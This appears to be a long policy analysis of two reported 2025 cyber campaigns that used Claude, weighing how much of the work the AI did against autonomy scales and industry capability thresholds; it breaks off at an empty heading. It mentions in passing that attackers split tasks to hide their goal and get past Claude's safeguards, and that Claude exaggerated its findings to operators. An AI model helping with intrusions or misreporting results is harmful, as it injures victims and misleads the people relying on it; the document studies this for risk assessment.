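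Volexity, OpenAI, the European Commission and the NCSC confirm a general trend in which attackers went from using AI as an assistant to letting it run much of an intrusion. They do not confirm the figures from 2025, because none of them was describing the espionage campaign or measured how much of an attack AI had carried out. Anthropic's description of the spies' methods is easier to believe now that other attackers are working in a similar way with software anyone can download. However, its estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work still depends entirely on logs that only Anthropic has seen.

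## What the 80 to 90 percent figure measures

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but it has not explained what it counted, so even someone with access to the logs could not check the figure. The company described it as a share of several different totals and never gave a unit, such as hours, commands or decisions. Depending on the unit, Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign is compatible with an AI share of anywhere from a third to 99 percent.

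### The changing total

Anthropic wrote in the summary of its full report that AI executed 80 to 90 percent of "tactical operations". Later in the report, it applied the figure to "all tactical work" and put the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". In the announcement, it said AI performed 80 to 90 percent of the whole campaign.

"Tactical operations" and "all tactical work" probably mean the same thing, but total effort should be larger because it should also include choosing the targets, tricking Claude into taking part and building the attack framework, all of which people did. If the tactical work took 100 hours, Claude did 85 of them, and people spent another 50 hours on everything else, Claude's share of the total would be 85 hours out of 150, or 57 percent. Claude's shares of the tactical work and of the total effort can match only if people did almost no other work,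 or if Anthropic left that work out of the total.

Other writers again changed what the figure was a percentage of. Fortune (2025) applied it to the work done in the attack. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think-tank, wrote that AI agents had executed "up to 90% of the attack", which omits the lower end of the range. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from IAPS, another think-tank, made it a share of the "offensive operation". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applied it to "the effort involved in an intrusion". Readers could easily take "intrusion" to mean a successful break-in, but most of the spies' attempts failed, and the few that worked may have needed more human help than the rest.

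### Calculating the share from Anthropic's examples

Anthropic's two timed examples, the break-in and the database theft, make it possible to try out different units.

In the break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so Claude's share of the total time was between 86 percent (60 of 70 minutes) and 99 percent (240 of 242 minutes). In the database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes, which gives the same range.

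Those extremes pair the shortest job with the longest review and the longest job with the shortest review. If longer jobs got longer reviews, Claude's share would be 95 to 97 percent, well above Anthropic's estimate. For Claude's share of a four-hour job to be 80 to 90 percent, the operator would have to spend 27 minutes to an hour on it. So Anthropic probably wasn't measuring time, unless people spent much more time on the parts of the campaign for which it gave no times.

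Counting actions gives results within Anthropic's range. The database example lists nine actions for Claude and two for the operator, so Claude did nine of eleven, or 82 percent. In the break-in, it did 14 of 16, or 88 percent. But the result depends on how finely Anthropic divided the work. Anthropic grouped Claude's 14 actions in the break-in into five tasks. Counting those tasks against the operator's two actions gives Claude five of seven, or 71 percent.

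If the figure measured the AI's share of requests, it would be far higher than 80 to 90 percent. If attacking one target took 1,000 requests from the AI and six messages from a person, the AI's share would be over 99 percent.

Claude's share of the work could also be measured by the number of people it replaced. Klein estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken about ten people. If one operator with Claude did the work of ten, Claude replaced nine of them, or 90 percent. There is no sign that Anthropic arrived at its figure this way. This measure has a clearer meaning than a count of steps, but it depends on a guess about how many people the work would have needed.

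Counting the phases that could proceed without a person gives a much lower result, two of six, or 33 percent. People ran the first phase and had to approve something in the third, fourth and fifth. Only the second, surveying the targets, and the sixth, writing the records, could proceed without them.

| What one counts | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Time, in either example | 86 to 99% |
| Time, if longer jobs got longer reviews | 95 to 97% |
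| Actions in the database theft | 9 of 11, or 82% |
| Actions in the break-in | 14 of 16, or 88% |
| Claude's tasks and the operator's actions in the break-in | 5 of 7, or 71% |
| Requests, assuming 1,000 from the AI and six human messages | Over 99% |
| People replaced, on Klein's estimate | 9 of 10, or 90% |
| Phases that needed no human start or approval | 2 of 6, or 33% |

### Why a high share can be ordinary

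A network scanner can do as high a share of the work as Claude did, even though it only follows its program. Someone who spends five minutes setting one up and leaves it running for eight hours has contributed 1 percent of the time, and the scanner may have sent many thousands of requests in response to a single command.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) distinguishes automation from autonomy. An automated system carries out predefined tasks without human help, while an autonomous one adapts to situations its designers did not foresee. The paper puts scanners and scripted attacks near the bottom of its autonomy scale, however much labour they save. The spies ran scanners through Claude, so some of the time and requests that Anthropic attributes to the AI may have come from the scanners.

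Ordinary programmers also leave most of the work to Claude Code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The researchers had an AI model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each to Claude or the user. They separated planning decisions, about what to do, from execution decisions, about how to do it. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

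Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions in everyday use, the bottom of the range Anthropic reported for the spies. A typical session had about four prompts, and each prompt set off an average of about ten actions. Claude therefore accounted for roughly 40 of the 44 prompts and actions, or 91 percent.

If "tactical work" means roughly what these researchers call execution, 80 to 90 percent is about normal for Claude Code. Claude's share of the planning would be more revealing, but Anthropic has not published it for either campaign. The comparison with ordinary Claude Code use is imperfect because the study left out non-interactive use, where a program sends the prompts, and the spies' framework worked largely that way. To apply the study's method to the spies' logs, Anthropic would have to divide the decisions among the operators, the people who programmed the framework, and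 Claude.

### How much skill a few decisions contain

Anthropic's estimate of four to six human decisions "per hacking campaign" seems to mean per target, since operators started each campaign by entering a target. With roughly 30 targets, that would be 120 to 180 decisions in all, or fewer if some attacks failed before reaching the later approval points.

The figure is a poor measure of how much the people contributed. Some of the messages Klein described needed no skill. Technology Magazine (2026) quotes him giving "Thank you for this information" as an example, which involves no decision. "Yes, continue" gives permission, but a program could send it if the operator always approves.

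But a short message can also contain most of the skill in an operation. Suppose Claude proposes a method that would set off an alarm, and an operator who knows the target's defences replies, "Don't continue." That message may save the whole attack, but it takes a second and would barely count in a measure based on time or number of actions. If a nervous operator with no such knowledge sent the same message, Anthropic could not tell the two cases apart from the logs unless the operator gave a reason or Anthropic could see what would have happened otherwise.

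An operator's judgement also depends on what the AI reports. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) argues that human approval becomes a weaker safeguard as AI systems get better at generating and framing the options. A person who sees only a summary and a recommendation may be formally in charge without knowing enough to disagree. The spies had some reason to be sceptical, because Claude exaggerated its findings, but Anthropic has not said how often they rejected its recommendations, which would be more informative than the number of approvals.

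### The longest run without a person

One better measure is how long the AI worked before anyone stepped in. In the database theft, it worked for two to six hours. The break-in took one to four hours, but the AI worked alone for less than that because the operator approved the attack partway through.

These runs were long for the time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds. In late September 2025, soon after Anthropic detected the espionage campaign, fewer than one turn in a thousand lasted 25 minutes. Even the shortest time in the database example is almost five times that. The length of the runs is better evidence than the 80 to 90 percent figure that the campaign was unusual.

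The two measurements are not quite the same, though. Whenever Claude stopped, the framework could send it a new instruction, so six hours without human involvement might have consisted of hundreds of short turns. Duration also depends on speed. A large download makes a run longer without making the AI more autonomous, and a better model may finish the same work sooner.

METR avoids this problem by measuring tasks by the time a skilled person would need to do them. But its tests measure what a model can do alone, not how much freedom users give it in practice. Investigators of a real attack could report both the length of the longest run and the time a human hacker would have needed for the same work.

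### Interventions per breach

Counting interventions is only useful alongside a count of successes, because an AI left to fail on its own needs no interventions. If all 30 targets needed four to six human decisions each and the spies breached four of them, people made 30 to 45 decisions per breach. That is an upper estimate, since attacks that failed early would have needed fewer decisions.

Anthropic reported that, in its own staff's use of Claude Code, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Together, these figures are much better evidence of growing independence than the fall in interventions alone.

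More interventions don't necessarily mean that the AI is less capable. Experienced users of Claude Code were about twice as likely as new ones to let it act without asking for approval, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had apparently stopped checking every step and started watching for problems. An expert spy might likewise interrupt more often than a novice because he notices more mistakes.

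It would help to know why people stepped in. Anthropic sorted the interruptions in ordinary use by reason. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. If Anthropic sorted the spies' messages the same way, outsiders could see how many gave permission and how many contributed expertise.

### Success without the person

The most direct test of what the human operators contributed would be to rebuild the framework, run it against a practice network and have a program answer "yes" at every approval point. If the attack succeeded as often as it did with people in charge, the operators had contributed authority but little skill. If it usually failed, the operators were essential, even if they did only 1 percent of the work by time.

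A second experiment could keep the operator and remove the framework. IAPS argues that Claude Code alone could not conduct autonomous cyber operations, so the spies had to build software around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists typical failures of AI systems in long attacks, such as issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of the state of the operation and failing to recover from simple errors without help. The spies' framework kept track of the operation for Claude, so removing it would probably have made Claude much less effective. If so, the programmers deserve some of the credit for the AI's 80 to 90 percent.

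Nobody has published either experiment for the espionage campaign. A later intrusion went further. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, describes a breach, disclosed by Hugging Face in July 2026, that an autonomous agent system carried out from end to end. The system was made up of models under evaluation and took thousands of individual actions. But this happened ten months later, so it is weak evidence about what Claude could have done without its operators in September 2025.

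None of these measures shows how much uplift AI provided. AI adds little if it does 90 percent of a job that a free script could have done, but it may make the whole attack possible by doing just 10 percent if the attacker could not have done that part without it. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic assessed uplift by asking how AI had changed the speed, scale and depth of each operation.

### Scales of autonomy

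Researchers have proposed several scales that describe autonomy in words instead of percentages. Mayoral-Vilches's scale is specific to cybersecurity and runs from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the AI suggests what to do and a person does it. At Level 3, the AI can carry out complete attack sequences but needs people to handle unusual cases and check its findings. At Level 4, the AI does the whole job with minimal human help, and at Level 5 it needs no help.

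Both campaigns were above Level 2, because Claude carried out attacks itself. Mayoral-Vilches argues that a system that requires human clicks can be at most Level 3, so the espionage campaign belongs at that level. The extortion campaign probably does too, since its operator kept directing Claude. His scale is therefore too coarse to show the escalation that Anthropic described. It also fits criminals and spies poorly, because he designed it for security testing and expects a Level 4 system to help fix the flaws it finds.

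Saito and colleagues instead classify an operation by how much a person specifies before launching it. They developed their scale to help decide when a civilian who launches an AI cyberattack is taking a direct part in hostilities under the laws of war. At Level 1, the person specifies the target, the method and every step. At Level 2, the person specifies the target and the type of method, and at Level 3, only the target. At Level 4, the person gives a class of targets or a general scope, and the AI picks the specific targets and methods. At Level 5, the person states only an objective.

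The espionage campaign is at about Level 4, because the operators named an organisation and Claude worked out which of its systems to attack and how. The extortion campaign is also at Level 4, because the operator chose a type of VPN and Claude found organisations that used it. The extortionist arguably left more decisions to Claude, since the espionage operators chose each victim themselves.

Both classifications could be too high. The extortionist's instruction file contained attack methods, which would bring parts of that campaign down towards Level 2. The spies' framework may have had some methods fixed in its code, and those would count as specified by people. Saito and colleagues also deliberately leave out approvals during the operation, which seem to be where the two campaigns differed most.

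*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures and misuse involving AI agents, does take account of approvals. It calls an agent "approval-gated" if a consequential action must be explicitly confirmed, and "semi-autonomous" if it takes several consequential actions within a user's task without approval for each. The extortion campaign looks semi-autonomous, at least if the operator had turned off Claude Code's confirmations, as in Anthropic's simulated example. The espionage campaign has features of both categories, because Claude issued many commands without approval but had to wait for permission to break in. Someone applying these definitions strictly could rate it as less autonomous than the extortion campaign.

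Other scales fit Anthropic's account better. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a general five-level scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. At Level 3, an AI does most tasks independently but relies on a person for "critical determinations", which fits the espionage campaign almost exactly. The extortion campaign could be Level 2 or 3, depending on how much its operator directed the AI. In *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the highest level covers systems that carry out end-to-end tasks with "minimal or no human intervention". The espionage campaign could qualify for that level despite its human approval points, although it is only in the middle of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale.

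| Scale | Extortion campaign | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Mayoral-Vilches (0 to 5) | 3 | 3 |
| Saito and colleagues (1 to 5) | 4, but lower where the instruction file set the method | 4, but lower if the framework set the method |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (1 to 5) | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| *A Survey on Agentic Security* (0 to 3) | Unclear | 3, if the approvals count as minimal intervention |
| *The Agent Incident Registry* | Semi-autonomous | Approval-gated or semi-autonomous |

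These readings rely on incomplete public accounts, and the logs might change several of them. Investigators also have no agreed way to record autonomy when they describe an attack. Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 of their observations of malicious activity to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, but the catalogue had no entry for an AI that linked the stages of an attack by itself. In June 2026, they wrote that they were discussing with MITRE how to add such behaviour.

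## Whether either campaign crossed a threshold

Neither campaign shows that Claude had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold or could cause the kind of network compromise that Meta wanted to prevent. The espionage campaign is a close case for OpenAI's High threshold. Both probably meet a lower standard that Google DeepMind dropped in September 2025, which covered models that make attacks on poorly defended organisations much cheaper.

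This is only a comparison. OpenAI's and Google's thresholds did not bind Anthropic, so Anthropic broke no commitment if Claude met one of them. California's SB 53 bound no one until it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Anthropic noted when it published its compliance framework. Google's standard was still current when Anthropic detected the espionage campaign, but Google withdrew it about a week later.

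The thresholds concern what a model can do, which has to be inferred here from reports of how attackers used Claude. A condition counts as met below if the campaign, as Anthropic reported it, shows that Claude could do what the condition describes when using the attackers' software. It counts as not met if the reported facts fall short of the condition, although Claude may have been capable of more than the attackers got it to do. It counts as unknown if Anthropic published too little to tell.

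### Whether human approval defeats "end-to-end"

The AI industry has not settled how much human involvement an attack can have and still count as end-to-end. The Frontier Model Forum reports a general consensus that a model needs extra safeguards once it can fully automate attacks without human intervention. But in the same document it describes most companies' thresholds as covering "fully, or mostly, automated cyberattacks with minimal human intervention". The espionage campaign meets only the second, looser version. Anthropic claimed only that the attack ran "without substantial human intervention", which also allows for human approvals.

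For a capability threshold, the reason for the approvals should matter. A government might want an official to authorise every break-in, whether the hackers are people or software. The attacks would work just as well without that rule, so it isn't evidence of any limit in the model's abilities. But if the person giving approval catches mistakes that would otherwise ruin the attack, that person is doing part of the work, and a model that depends on such help can't carry out the whole operation alone.

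Some of the spies' approvals seem to have only given Claude permission to continue, while others seem to have required the operators to check its work. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude tested its attack code against the target and got a response before the operator reviewed it. That test should have exposed a false claim of success, so the operator had little to do except decide whether to proceed. Stolen data was harder to judge automatically, since Claude sometimes presented public information as a discovery. Klein said that Claude also exaggerated its access, so the operators may have needed to check some of the break-ins too.

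An approval therefore disqualifies an operation only if the attack would have failed without it, and nobody has published an experiment that tests this. The operators' choice of targets seems a weaker objection, because a client who hires human hackers also names the target, and the hackers still carry out the whole attack.

The Frontier Model Forum worries about full automation partly because an operator's expertise and availability limit a human-assisted attack, while an autonomous system could attack many targets at once without stopping. The spies attacked many targets at once, but their activity mostly followed office hours, so the operators' availability probably still limited the campaign.

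### OpenAI's High threshold

OpenAI rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. Skilled people's time is the obvious bottleneck, and the espionage campaign seems to have needed very little of it per target. In Anthropic's two timed examples, the operator spent at most ten minutes reviewing a break-in and twenty reviewing a data theft. At that rate, one operator could approve both for all 30 targets in 15 hours. Claude's work would take 90 to 300 hours, but many instances could do it in parallel.

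The operators surely spent longer than that, because the examples leave out the time needed to start attacks, review stolen passwords and deal with failures. But even if the reviews took ten times as long, one person could finish them in less than four working weeks, so a few minutes of approval may not be a bottleneck.

The best argument that the campaign showed High capability does not depend on how well the victims were defended. A model can also qualify as High by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", and OpenAI does not require the target to be hardened. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude found and exploited a vulnerability, although a person had to approve the attack. A flaw that lets spies into an organisation they want to enter is operationally relevant on any sensible reading.

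One successful example doesn't prove much, though. The group breached at most four of its roughly 30 targets, and Anthropic has not said how many of those breaches began with a flaw that Claude found. If Claude usually failed to get in, finding a way into these organisations was still a bottleneck. People also chose every target and authorised each escalation. If OpenAI meant "automating" to exclude operations in which people make those decisions, the campaign doesn't reach High by either route.

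Nobody has shown how well defended the victims were, which matters for a threshold that covers operations against "reasonably hardened targets". IAPS wrote that this appeared to be the first publicly known case of AI autonomously attacking "well-defended targets" in the real world. The same memo said such operations could exploit existing gaps, such as unpatched systems or default passwords, though a network that still has default passwords is not very well defended. IAPS may have been referring to the kind of organisation attacked. Large technology companies and banks usually spend heavily on security, but attackers look for a single machine that has been overlooked.

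Even a full account of the victims' defences might not settle the matter. The Frontier Model Forum found limited consensus on what counts as best practice in security. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists "reasonably" among the undefined qualifiers that make thresholds difficult to enforce.

On balance, a company that saw its own model do what Claude did for the spies would have had good reason to treat that model as High as a precaution, but this does not show that Claude met the definition.

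OpenAI's December 2025 description of High would be easier to meet. Claude gave the spies meaningful assistance with complex intrusions into companies, so the remaining doubt is whether those intrusions were stealthy enough. Anthropic quickly detected the campaign on its own systems, but it has not said whether any victim had noticed the intruders.

An older OpenAI test would have been even easier to meet. Jackson and colleagues point out that the company's 2023 draft framework measured productivity, for example by whether a model more than doubled operators' speed at key hacking tasks. If one operator did the work of ten people, as Klein estimated, Claude easily met that test. OpenAI later dropped the measure, but Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

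The extortion campaign is a weaker candidate for High. One person may have attacked a new organisation roughly every two days, but that person gave instructions throughout and may have remained the bottleneck. It is also unclear how often Claude found the way in. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, anticipated this sort of case. It objected that High requires "automating", although AI might massively increase what human attackers can do before it automates their work.

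### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Both campaigns fall well short of the Critical threshold, which a model can reach by developing zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. Anthropic did not report that Claude had found a zero-day in either campaign. It also did not say whether anyone already knew about the flaw in its break-in example, which may have been new if it was in software the victim had written for itself. But a single new flaw would fall far short of exploits for many critical systems, and a person had to approve its use.

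A model can also reach Critical by devising and carrying out novel strategies for whole attacks. Graham testified that the espionage campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. The extortionist targeted organisations with vulnerable VPNs, an old method.

Running an intrusion with a team of AI agents could be called a novel strategy, but the idea came from the spies, and OpenAI's Critical threshold requires the model to devise the strategy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls and cybersecurity, states that the espionage campaign "marked a qualitative change". OpenAI similarly reserves Critical for a "qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm", but faster espionage with familiar tools is not obviously a new route to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

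Claude did not act from only a high-level goal in either campaign. The spies split their attack into small jobs, which hid the goal from Claude and got them past its safeguards. Some instances of Claude may have planned jobs for others, but Anthropic doesn't describe any that received a single broad aim and worked out the rest. The spies' campaign is therefore poor evidence of what Claude could have done with a simple goal and no safeguards. The extortionist gave Claude detailed attack methods and then kept steering it.

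### Google DeepMind's and Meta's thresholds

Google DeepMind's autonomy level covered models that attackers could use to "drastically reduce the cost" of end-to-end attacks on organisations with limited security. The extortion campaign fits this definition better than any other. The operator picked victims partly because their passwords seemed easy to guess or steal, and according to Anthropic one person achieved what would normally take a criminal team. There are no figures for the cost with and without AI, so the case that AI reduced it "drastically" depends on Anthropic's comparison with a team. The operator's constant involvement does not count against the campaign meeting the definition, because Google gave full automation only as an example of how costs might fall.

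Most of the spies' targets probably had strong security. The espionage campaign could still qualify, because a model that makes attacks on strong targets cheaper can presumably do the same for weak ones. Klein's estimate implies that AI cut the staff needed from about ten people to one. The spies also had to pay for their attack framework, but they could spread that cost over 30 targets. Google's original 2024 wording, by contrast, required a model capable of "fully automating" opportunistic attacks, and neither campaign demonstrated that capability.

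Google DeepMind's "uplift" level of early 2025 required a tenfold reduction in the cost of high-impact attacks. The company had in mind fairly well-resourced attackers and targets such as critical businesses and national government bodies, which closely matches the espionage campaign. Klein's estimate of the saving is exactly tenfold, but it covers only staff, and including the cost of the attack framework would reduce it. It is also unclear whether the attacks were "high impact", since Anthropic has said little about what the spies took.

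Meta's 2025 outcome was much harder to reach. As Jackson and colleagues quote it, Meta's scenario involved "complete end to end automation" against a fully patched network with state-of-the-art protection. People took part in both campaigns, so neither was completely automated. Some of the extortionist's victims probably also lacked the protection Meta described, because an organisation has no working second check on users' identity if a guessed password is enough to get through its gateway. The spies' victims may have had better protection, but Anthropic did not say.

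A model reached Meta's critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" the attack. Anthropic wrote that the espionage case probably reflected consistent patterns across frontier models. If so, the spies might have been able to carry out the attack with a competitor's model, in which case Claude would not have met this condition.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, offers another possible standard. Its lower cyber tier, which was already in the August 2025 version, covers models that can autonomously carry out damaging attacks at no greater cost than human experts. Under METR's proposed test, a model must succeed half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. In November, five days after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, METR added a higher tier with a figure of 40 hours.

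Evaluators using these figures would not have to count approvals, but the figures are difficult to apply to a real campaign. Anthropic has not said how long an expert would have needed to do Claude's work. Four breaches in 30 attempts is a success rate far below half, but unlike a test challenge, which always has a solution, a real target may have no flaw that anyone could find.

### Oversight when the human is the attacker

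The condition in SB 53 that matters most here is that the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" (analysis for the California Assembly, 2025).

Human oversight of AI usually means that someone watches the system to stop it from doing harm. The spies instead supervised Claude to make sure their attacks went as planned. If "oversight" means protection against harm, their approvals don't qualify, and both campaigns ran without any oversight.

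But that reading would make the condition almost meaningless for crime. Every criminal who uses an AI agent wants the crime to succeed, so every such attack would lack oversight, even if the criminal dictated each command. The words "intervention" and "supervision" also describe what a person does, whatever the motive. The more natural reading is that the law covers models that no human is really controlling, so an attacker can provide meaningful oversight even for a bad purpose.

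The approvals would still have to be more than a formality. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, described the spies' role as "minimal engagement and supervision", limited to starting the campaign and making key decisions. Minimal supervision can still be meaningful, because a short review can be enough to stop an attack from going further. Klein's examples include operators who told Claude not to continue or questioned a result that looked wrong. The extortionist was more closely involved, so that campaign is an easier case.

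Under this interpretation, the more closely a criminal directs an AI-run attack, the less likely this part of the law is to cover it, however much damage the attack does. The provision works better as a rule about AI that acts by itself than about hacking.

The model must also have materially contributed to the harm, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. Claude clearly contributed to whatever harm the two campaigns did, but the amount of harm is a separate condition.

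### The verdicts

| Condition | Extortion campaign | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High: removes bottlenecks to scale | Unknown | Unknown: little human time per target, but few breaches |
| OpenAI, High: automates whole operations | Not met: the operator kept directing Claude | Unknown: some approvals may have been essential |
| OpenAI, High: reasonably hardened targets | Unknown | Unknown |
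| OpenAI, High: automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Unknown | Met in Anthropic's example, if approval is allowed |
| OpenAI, Critical: zero-days without human intervention | Not met | Not met |
| OpenAI, Critical: novel strategy | Not met | Not met |
| OpenAI, Critical: only a high-level goal | Not met | Not met |
| Google, autonomy level (2024): full automation | Not met | Not met |
| Google DeepMind, autonomy level (2025): much cheaper attacks on weak targets | Met, on Anthropic's account | Met, on Klein's estimate and if the method also works on weaker targets |
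| Google DeepMind, uplift level (2025): tenfold saving on high-impact attacks | Unknown | Unknown, but close |
| Meta (2025): complete automation | Not met | Not met |
| Meta (2025): best-practice protection | Not met for some victims | Unknown |
| Meta (2025): uniquely enabled by the model | Unknown | Unknown |
| SB 53: no meaningful human oversight | Not met | Not met |
| SB 53: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident | Not met | Unknown, but nothing suggests it |

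### Automation and severity

If all 17 organisations in the extortion campaign had each paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million. OpenAI's standard for severe economic harm is hundreds of billions of dollars. Even $100 billion is almost 12,000 times that total.

A data theft can cause damage beyond the ransom. The organisation may have to pay for investigators, lawyers, repairs and fines, whether or not it pays the criminal. Patients and employees whose records the criminal stole could suffer fraud or embarrassment long afterwards. The defence documents might be worth far more to a foreign government than any ransom.

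There is no public estimate of these costs. But even if they brought the total to a hundred times the hypothetical ransoms, it would be $850 million, below the $1 billion that SB 53 requires from a single incident. The law's other measure, death or serious injury to more than 50 people, is relevant because the victims included healthcare providers and emergency services. But Anthropic reported no injuries, and the criminal copied files instead of locking the victims out of their systems.

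The financial cost of espionage is harder to estimate. If the spies breached four organisations, each would have had to lose an average of $25 billion for the total to reach $100 billion, and nobody has suggested losses near that size. The eventual harm could still be greater than Anthropic could see, because the group apparently passed its access to other teams.

A campaign can be highly automated and still do limited damage, because automation mainly affects how many attacks a person can run. The damage depends on which systems the attackers reach and what they do there. Claude could copy a company's database without human help, and most of the harm would still fall on that company and its customers. The Frontier Model Forum gives NotPetya, malware released in 2017, as an example of a catastrophic attack. It did enormous damage without an AI agent because it spread by itself and destroyed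 data.

However, the limited damage does not show that Claude was below High. OpenAI intends High to identify abilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and one of its main worries is the number of attacks. A thousand extortionists, each working at the pace of the one in 2025, would collect $102 billion in a year if every victim paid $500,000. Far fewer would pay, but the calculation shows how a model could contribute to severe harm through many small campaigns.

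Some companies include damage in their threshold definitions. According to Jackson and colleagues, G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, sets a threshold that covers automated attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" that could cause "critical damage". Under that wording, the victims' defences would not matter, and whether a campaign crossed the threshold would depend largely on the severity of the damage.

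*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes when a company runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it. It predicted that small-scale misuse would probably happen and be discovered before large-scale misuse. Both 2025 campaigns fit that prediction. The reasoning would not apply to a model that the attackers had downloaded.

### What analysts have concluded

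No developer appears to have said publicly whether either campaign met a capability threshold. Anthropic's November report does not mention thresholds, although the company wrote that the attack had informed its "cyber harm policy frameworks".

The International AI Safety Report came closest to a verdict, stating that nobody had reported a fully autonomous, end-to-end attack. IAPS took a similar view of the espionage campaign, calling the system "semi-autonomous" and the people its supervisors. Its later summary, *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, said AI agents had carried out "significant portions" of state-sponsored campaigns, but treated AI that could plan, execute and sustain sophisticated operations entirely by itself as a future development.

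Jackson and colleagues described both campaigns and tabulated the companies' thresholds in the same paper, but did not compare the campaigns with the thresholds. In January 2026, two months after the espionage campaign was disclosed, they called the end-to-end compromise of a fully patched, well-protected network a "low-probability" event for the time being. They evidently did not think the spies had shown that AI could do this routinely. They contrasted the espionage campaign with the extortion case, in which humans "remained heavily involved in directing operations".

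They also warned that companies that focus on such rare events may overlook how AI is changing the techniques attackers already use. Both 2025 campaigns relied mainly on existing techniques.

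## What tests of the models showed before and after the campaigns

Anthropic's tests in 2025 showed that Claude was getting better at many of the individual skills a hacker needs, but they gave little warning that attackers would soon use it to carry out most of an intrusion. When the company released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, it reported that testers' feedback suggested the model was "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". About two weeks earlier, Anthropic had detected the espionage campaign, in which it says AI did most of the tactical work.

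These statements don't quite contradict each other, because the testers were judging a model, while the spies also had an attack framework to run it, people to correct its mistakes and about 30 organisations to try it on.

### Anthropic's tests in 2025

AI companies publish the results of pre-deployment tests in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, lists tests of the models' ability to attack websites, cryptography, programs and networks. Irregular, a security company then called Pattern Labs, gave both models 48 challenges of this kind. Opus 4 solved 31 (65 percent) and Sonnet 4 solved 25 (52 percent), according to Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy*. Opus 4 also solved 22 of 39 puzzles (56 percent) from Cybench, a benchmark drawn from hacking competitions, The Stack reported.

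The two companies concluded that models were advancing towards human-level hacking in some situations. In Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (July 2025), they wrote that Opus 4 had become much better at changing its approach after a failure. In the extortion campaign, Claude similarly found other ways to disguise its malware when the first attempts failed. Adaptability matters more in a long intrusion than in a short puzzle, so this observation was probably a better warning than the scores.

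Anthropic's evaluation included simulated networks as well as puzzles. The system card lists some network challenges with a "cyber harness", meaning extra software around the model. The company therefore knew that a model's results depend partly on what people build around it.

In August, Anthropic released Opus 4.1 without a full new round of testing. Its policy required one only if a model had at least four times the "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for gains in efficiency) of the last fully tested model, or if six months of further training and better ways of using the model had accumulated. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, according to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, although the company ran some automated tests voluntarily. The espionage campaign was discovered less than four months after the release of Opus 4, so attackers could do a lot with a model before the six-month rule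 required new testing.

Sonnet 4.5 got a fuller set of tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists Cybench, tests of finding and patching flaws, more of Irregular's challenges and a set of cyber ranges. Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* explains that the model had to find a hidden flag in each challenge, even those that simulated an attack on a network.

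Scores rose on every test. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to solve a Cybench puzzle in one attempt than Opus 4.1 was in ten. But Sonnet 4.5 still failed the hardest challenges, and Anthropic considered the improvement roughly in line with the model's better programming and performance on long tasks.

The company also said it had focused on finding flaws, patching them and "basic penetration testing" because it thought these skills would benefit defenders, CyberScoop reported. Penetration testing means breaking into a system with the owner's permission. Much of what the spies had Claude do was similar basic work, but without permission. They did not need the advanced operations that the testers thought Claude could not carry out.

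### The models behind the campaigns

Anthropic has not said which Claude model the attackers used in either campaign. The spies probably did not use Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic detected them in mid-September and did not release that model until September 29. They more likely used Opus 4, Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4, or several models for different tasks.

The gap between the tests and the campaign is wider than it first appears. The testers doubted that Sonnet 4.5 could run a mostly autonomous operation, but the spies had apparently come close to running one with an older model that did worse on the same tests.

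It is harder to guess which model the extortionist used. Anthropic dated the extortion campaign to June, soon after it released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. If the campaign lasted three months, as Klein said, the operator may have begun with an older model, such as Sonnet 3.7.

The model used inside the victims' networks could have been either Opus 4 or Sonnet 4. This uncertainty matters because their scores on Irregular's challenges differed by 13 percentage points.

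### What the tests left out

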